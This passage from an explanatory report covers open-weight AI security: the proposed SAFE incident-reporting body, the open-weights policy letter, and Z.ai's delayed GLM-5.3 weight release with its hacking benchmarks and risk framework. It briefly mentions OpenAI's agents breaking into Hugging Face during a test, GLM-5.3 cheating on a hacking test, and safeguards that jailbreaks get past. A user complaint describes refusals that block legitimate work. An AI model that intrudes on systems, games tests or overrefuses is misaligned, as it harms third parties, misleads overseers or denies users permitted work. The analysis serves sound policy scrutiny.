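- The member would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it.
- An update on repairs would follow within 90 days.

The member would also keep the evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists this evidence as prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a full timeline. SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and might publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking outgoing network connections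 by default, listing the targets an agent may contact, and stopping the agent automatically when its permission is uncertain.

These measures concern how companies run agents. Most of the faults that outsiders found in OLMo and gpt-oss-20b, such as invented legislation and dangerous advice in Hausa, would not count as incidents under the draft. They belong in flaw reports, which go through separate channels such as FLARE-AI.

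SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invited comments on the draft. It does not appear to have announced any case by December 2026.

### Why a company might keep quiet

OpenAI and Anthropic, which developed the models in the incidents that prompted the proposal, do not belong to the alliance. If SAFE had existed in July, Hugging Face could have reported the attack as its victim, but it did not yet know which model was responsible. Its logs recorded what the agents did on its systems, while OpenAI had the prompts and the test records. OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, instead chose METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to assess the agents' behaviour and publish their own account, so outsiders could still learn from the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

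Members would have reasons to stay silent too. The drafters cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots confidentially report mistakes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina recalls reporting himself after he misheard an instruction and briefly entered controlled airspace. NASA had no power to punish him, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity from the aviation regulator. SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that report.

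If reporting an incident cost a company $1 million in lost business and getting caught hiding it cost $5 million, reporting would have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of getting caught was above 20%. A company whose agent breaks into another firm may well be found out, but a near miss that no outsider noticed will probably stay secret. SAFE could therefore receive reports of incidents that would have become public anyway, but not hear about many near misses. In aviation, near-miss reports are among the most useful because nobody has been hurt yet. Immunity would lower the cost of reporting, though lawmakers may be less willing to offer it to a company whose agents break into other firms than to a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace.

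Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the software that runs an agent's tools to a flight recorder, because it can log everything the agent does. Crash investigators have the legal power to take a flight recorder, but SAFE would have to rely on members to hand over their logs, as NASA relies on pilots who choose to write to it. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy head of information security, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. That is mildly encouraging, but companies can support a draft without having to admit anything.

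### Findings for members or for everyone

Reports that only members could read would be a club good, like the attacks that sponsors received from Gray Swan's 2025 contest. It is unclear how much of a confidential report other members would see. Under the draft, SAFE can publish its recommendations, and its findings would be a public good to the extent that it publishes them.

Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. NASA similarly keeps reporters' identities secret while opening its database and safety bulletins to every pilot. His concern is particularly relevant to open weights, because a university or small business can run an agent on a downloaded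 model without joining anything, and it may repeat mistakes that members already understand. An outsider's badly controlled agent might then harm members.

Keeping some benefits for members could reduce the free-rider problem, in which a company uses the shared lessons but reports nothing. SAFE could give contributors extra benefits, such as early warnings or help with an investigation, and still publish the lessons later. Companies may also need a promise of secrecy before they report candidly. But if legal or commercial objections can delay publication indefinitely, SAFE could collect a lot of evidence that users of open models never see.

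### The companies' letter for open weights

Three days before the alliance's launch, 25 organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), a letter to American policymakers. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared data and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accepted that governments should act against unlawful copying.

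According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, though the letter never mentions China. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a ban on open-source models generally. Depending on its terms, a ban could have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2.

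Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), and there were 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). EleutherAI is on the longer list that Microsoft (2026) published that month. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. OpenAI and Google thus publicly supported open weights without joining the alliance, which would have expected them to share incidents under SAFE.

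Anthropic's most relevant evidence is the study by Fasano and colleagues, which found that GLM-5.3 has weak safeguards and strong hacking ability. The letter's signatories agree with Anthropic that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think the benefits of wider access outweigh these risks.

### Whether openness finds more flaws than it exposes

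The signatories' best argument is that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that many independent teams, with different skills and no loyalty to the developer, will find faults that one company misses. The Hugging Face attack supports the first claim, since the agents of a company that mostly sells closed models carried it out during that company's own test. The outside re-tests of the TAR safeguard support the second.

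However, finding a flaw protects people only if they receive a repair. Let p be the chance that someone reports a flaw before an attacker uses it, and r the share of the model's use that then receives a repair. On average, the protected share of use is pr. Suppose a closed model has p = 0.4 and r = 1, because its provider can update every customer at once, so its protected share is 40%. Publishing the weights might double p to 0.8, but if only 30% of use moves to the repaired version, the protected share falls to 24%. The open model would do better only if more than half of its use received the repair.

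These figures are invented, and no one seems to have measured either quantity for a real model, but they show where the two sides disagree. Supporters of open weights can argue that p is very low for closed models, because outsiders see so little, and that r is reasonably high for open models when a few hosting companies serve most users. Opponents can reply that r is close to zero among attackers, who matter most, and that publishing a flaw shows more attackers how to use it.

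As with flaw bounties, the argument for openness is strongest for flaws that hurt the person running the model. For flaws that let a user harm others, the signatories argue instead that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience supports this claim, although attackers can also download GLM-5.2. Who gains more from the model depends on who can act first on a newly found weakness. A security team with a maintained system and a tested open model may have the advantage, but a hospital running old software probably does not.

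### Nvidia's interests and the ownership of Hugging Face

Nvidia sells the processors that run most AI models. If thousands of organisations run open models themselves, the company gains customers and depends less on a few large AI companies, some of which design their own chips. Many other alliance members sell cloud computing, security products or software that works with any model. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Anthropic sells such access, and cheap open models compete with its products. Weatherford acknowledged a political purpose, saying Nvidia was trying "to get in front of this conversation" while new laws on open and closed models were under discussion.

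In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. The deal was confirmed a day after Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Once the purchase is complete, two of the five companies named as drafters of SAFE will have the same owner. This makes SAFE's proposed rule that no single vendor may control its findings more important.

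Hugging Face's neutrality also affects testing directly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the site, and a developer who regrets a release needs the host to halt downloads and point users to a safer version. Nvidia publishes its own open models, the Nemotron family, which compete with others on the site. A promise to stay open would prevent it from shutting rivals out, but a site's owner can still favour its own products in less obvious ways. It could rank its models higher in searches, attach warnings more readily to competitors' models, study who downloads which models, or make models easier to run on Nvidia's processors than on other manufacturers'.

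General assurances are hard to check. Nvidia could publish the site's rules for ranking, warnings and removals and let an independent body examine how staff apply them. It could also keep download records away from the teams that sell chips and develop Nemotron. In the meantime, developers have some protection because they can post the same weights on another site, and testers can compare the files' digital fingerprints to confirm that the copies match. Developers would find it harder to move the discussions, documentation and links to derivatives that have accumulated around each model on Hugging Face.

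## Z.ai's GLM-5.3: weights held back for testing

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, announced its next model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said in a Reuters report carried by The Standard that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai published the weights before the end of the month. It does not appear to have said who tested the model, what they found or what it changed as a result.

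### The scores behind the delay

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in. Z.ai trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), some of this training let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai had aimed to make the model better at finding flaws, but it also became better at building attacks.

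| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find a known flaw in source code and trigger it | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn browser flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Build working attacks (869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same tasks with more time | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

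These are Z.ai's own figures, and nobody outside the company had verified them when it announced the delay. The lead on CyberGym, about 11 of 1,507 tasks, is too small to mean much, especially since Z.ai ran the test only once. The improvement on ExploitBench is far larger, but the score includes partial credit, so 54.4% does not mean that more than half of the attacks worked. On the same test, Anthropic counted complete attacks in 12% of attempts.

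Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are within half a point of those CAISI published in July, which suggests that the company ran the test properly. Reuters attributes the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because it lacks the usual safeguards against hacking. But the model card labels them Fable 5, the version with those safeguards. If the model card is right, the table may understate what Anthropic's unrestricted model can do.

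Z.ai calculates the time limits on ExploitGym from an assumed speed for each model, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, rather than measuring elapsed time. The Italian technology company noze, in its blog post *GLM-5.3*, interprets this to mean that every model had the same number of tokens. It could also mean that GLM-5.3 had nearly three times as many tokens as Kimi K3, which would explain part of GLM-5.3's lead.

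### Who had the model in August

The public could use GLM-5.3 while its weights were withheld. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on launch day that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service already had access, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. Subscribers therefore probably had a more restricted version than the partners. During those two weeks, withholding the weights kept people from running the model without Z.ai's filters.

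According to The Standard, Z.ai mentioned launch partners but did not name them. A demonstration page, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, reproduces an application form for organisations in AI, security, research and technology, so outsiders could apparently ask to join. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that security teams in China helped Z.ai look for flaws in open-source software. These teams may have been among the partners, but using a model to search other people's code is different from testing the model's safeguards.

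There is also no public account of whether Z.ai paid the partners, let them fine-tune the model or read its internal states, or left them free to publish. OpenAI disclosed much more about the review of gpt-oss, including the reviewers' identities and their most urgent recommendations.

### What changed before the weights came out

Z.ai published the weights in the last week of August. According to noze, this happened on 25 August, three days before the deadline, which would leave 11 days for testing after the announcement. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports the company's account of about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. Hardening could mean training the model to refuse more requests, which would change the weights. It could also mean improving the filters on Z.ai's own service, which would not affect downloaded copies.

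The model card doesn't include refusal rates, results from attempts to break the safeguards, or a description of the hardening. Its scores on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are exactly those Z.ai announced on 14 August. If the company had retrained the model and rerun the tests, at least one score would almost certainly have changed slightly. Either the hardening didn't change the weights, or the card describes the model before it was hardened.

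The delay did not cover a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released Flash's weights while the larger model's were still due. Flash has about 321 billion weights, and the larger model has 753 billion. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the larger model, according to noze. Releasing Flash without a delay would make sense if it were much worse at hacking, but the larger model's card gives no scores for Flash.

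### Protections on a downloaded copy

Z.ai told reporters that it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. Most of them depend on Z.ai's own servers.

| Protection | On Z.ai's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Z.ai runs it | None, unless the user or host adds a filter |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Z.ai can watch and intervene | Z.ai sees nothing |
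| Trusted access for sensitive functions | Z.ai checks who the user is | Anyone can use whatever the weights can do |
| Training to refuse malicious tasks | Works unless a user gets around it | Works until someone gets around it or trains it away |
| Security review of large hosting firms | Does not apply | Applies only to firms above a revenue threshold |

Z.ai acknowledged on launch day that it could not control how people modified or used the published model, Axios reported. Refusal training is the only technical protection that remains once someone downloads the model, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it is weak. Without a figure from before the two weeks of hardening, nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether that work strengthened the refusal training.

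Weak safeguards can still hinder honest users. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, a post on the model's Hugging Face page, the user GrizzlyBear5678 complained of sometimes being unable to get anything done. This is one anonymous complaint, but it is compatible with Anthropic's result, since someone with a legitimate task may not think to try a jailbreak.

### The security review in the licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and earlier models under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions, but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. The newsletter Interconnects quotes the new clause covering companies that sell access to a model for others to run or fine-tune. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. According to noze, the clause exempts finished products with the model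 built in and services that only pass requests to another host.

A review of this kind could restore some of the oversight that Z.ai loses by publishing the weights. Z.ai could require a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft to screen requests and to cut off customers who attack other people's systems. It would also learn whom to contact when somebody finds a flaw, which developers of open models often don't know. But the licence leaves the scope and method of the review to Z.ai, so it is unclear from the text what a host has to do or what passing would prove to an outsider.

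The revenue threshold is also poorly matched to the danger, because it applies the review to large cloud companies, which already have security staff and reputations to protect. A small host with neither can offer the model without a review, and a criminal can use that host or rent processors and run a private copy. The clause also helps Z.ai commercially, because Z.ai sells access to the model and can now delay its largest potential competitors. Interconnects notes that MiniMax M3, another open-weight model, also requires an agreement above a revenue threshold, so these terms are not unusual among developers who want a share of the hosting business.

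### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a standard for such releases, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the best models available, and sorts them into three zones.

- Green: the developer may publish the weights. The risk has to be broadly acceptable even for copies that someone has stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm.
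- Yellow: the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or by hosting the model while it decides about the weights.
- Red: the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model turns out to belong here after publication, hosting sites and others have to limit the damage, because nobody can recall the weights.

To decide which side of the line a model falls on, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The model crosses the line when the risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can withstand. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year but not another, depending on how quickly most companies patch their software.

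The framework recommends a lower capability threshold for open weights than for closed models. A closed provider can reduce some of the risk by limiting how often people use a model, watching for abuse and banning offenders. A published model is available to everyone at once, from ordinary users to well-funded organisations. A professional team can remove its safeguards and post the modified version for people with no technical skill to download.

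Developers are also supposed to judge an open model by what a skilled attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. If a developer has already measured the model at its most dangerous, lowering the threshold further to allow for fine-tuning risks counting the same danger twice. The developer still has to allow for the loss of monitoring. The framework gives no figures and relies on an overall judgement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

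The framework's testing requirements are firmer. Auditors need full access to the weights and internal states, and worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning, like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, are necessary before publication. The framework also calls for repeating the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training.

### Z.ai as author and example

The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. It says that vetted partners evaluated the model first, that broader access followed, and that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The only source it cites is Z.ai's post on X of 14 August, which came out before the two weeks of testing began and so cannot show that Z.ai did what it intended. The order of events is also doubtful, because subscribers had the model on launch day.

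Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai. The other five work for the same organisation as Wagner, who praised the delay in August and is thanked in the framework for his comments. The praise and the example therefore both come from people close to the release, and neither adds independent evidence about what happened in those two weeks. These ties don't make the standard a bad one, since developers know things about releasing models that outsiders don't, and a company that helps to write a rule may be more willing to follow it.

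The standard is stricter than anything Z.ai is known to have done. GLM-5.3 scored higher than the best closed models on CyberGym and well below them on the other two tests. If CyberGym is the right comparison, the model falls under the framework's most demanding rules, which include an outside audit. Publishing the weights also removes the controls that make a yellow-zone model tolerable, so Z.ai should first have made sure that the risk from GLM-5.3 was acceptable even if someone modified it maliciously. It may have done so, but it has published no worst-case test. The framework came out more than two months after the weights, so Z.ai did not break a rule it had already adopted. Its next release will better show whether it intends to follow the framework.

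The framework leaves out loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot stop. It cites a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this danger more than a closed release would, and says the subject will be added if such evidence appears. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though their weights had not been published, so the danger is not limited to open models.

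Even so, the framework's own account of open weights gives a reason for concern. A provider can shut down a misbehaving agent that runs on its servers and withdraw the model behind it, but the developer of a published model may not know that the agent exists. This is an argument rather than evidence, and people who build the most autonomous agents may mostly use closed models. But the framework lowers its thresholds for hacking because developers lose control after release, and the same caution would have been reasonable here.

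### Thinking Machines and other proposals for staged release

Thinking Machines, the American company led by Mira Murati, had set out a similar approach two weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, dated 31 July 2026, calls safe open-weight models public goods because they spread AI development and safety work among many people. It accepts that misuse is a real risk and that release is irreversible. The company promises to test its models for safety and to research whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. It also proposes to prepare the outside world through staged releases, support for defenders and work with safety researchers.

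The main difference from Z.ai's approach is the research on separating abilities. If it succeeded, a developer could publish a model that was good at programming but poor at breaking into computers, and would have less need to hold anything back. GLM-5.3 looks like a hard case, because finding a flaw to repair it requires much the same skill as finding it to attack. But Z.ai also trained the model on hacking tasks, so its results don't show how much of its hacking ability would have appeared without that training. According to the framework, experiments that put selected abilities in separate modules, which a developer could withhold at release, have worked only at small scale.

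Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on launch day in July but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until after testing. Z.ai did the reverse, releasing the weights of the smaller Flash first and holding back those of GLM-5.3. Holding back a smaller model can be sensible if the developer hasn't finished testing it. More people can run a small model, so a fault in it may reach more users.

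Other writers want lasting restrictions. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) proposed a tiered approach to releasing weights, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai intended its restrictions on the weights to be temporary. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should not depend on a few closed providers for their defences. Verified downloads would address part of that objection, but the restriction would stop working once an approved user leaked the weights.

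### Two weeks with partners against open testing

One advantage of testing a model before publication is that the developer can still change every copy. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, and a fix from Z.ai would not automatically reach any of them.

Open testing involves far more people. Suppose ten expert partners each have an independent 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in two weeks. Together they have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A thousand less skilled outsiders with an independent 1% chance each are almost certain to find it, but the attackers among them may be almost certain to find it too. As with flaw bounties, the larger group is more useful for finding flaws that harm the person running the model than for finding flaws that help attackers.

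Far fewer people can test GLM-5.3 thoroughly than can download it. At one byte per weight, the file fills the memory of ten 80-gigabyte processors, and fine-tuning every weight would take about 150 of them. More laboratories can run compressed copies, but testing one may not show what the full model can do. Z.ai could have lent its partners the hardware for a worst-case test during the delay, when the result could still have affected the decision.

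Two weeks is enough for a good deal of standard testing. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. But two weeks is a short time to retrain a model of this size, measure the result, correct the original and test again. The outside review of gpt-oss took several weeks, even though the reviewers did no training of their own. Z.ai also announced an approximate release date for the weights before it had the test results. A target date helps customers plan, but it puts pressure on testers to finish and on the company to publish, and Z.ai does not appear to have said what result would have made it wait longer. The company lost little by waiting, because anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to get it through Z.ai.

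A delay can also give defenders time to repair their software. According to My Big Plunge, Z.ai reported that its models and the security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It had disclosed 53 publicly by launch and was still notifying the projects about the rest. Under the usual 90-day disclosure practice, many of these flaws could have remained unrepaired until November, but from late August anyone could use the same model to search for them. Finding them again would take skill and computing power, and other models might find them too. Still, if protecting those projects was one of the aims, two weeks was too short. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for their maintainers is useful, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to write patches.

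The partners' findings may have improved the model, but they have not helped anyone else judge it. Testers with no known connection to Z.ai have contributed more to public knowledge. Anthropic measured how easily the safeguards fail, Irregular caught the model cheating on a hacking test, and A Security found it unusually good at discovering flaws in web applications. Hugging Face users have proposed adding results from more benchmarks to the model's page. Z.ai could have kept the benefits of private testing and still informed the public better by naming the partners, reporting refusal rates before and after the hardening, and letting the partners publish once the weights were out. None of this would have revealed anything an attacker could use.
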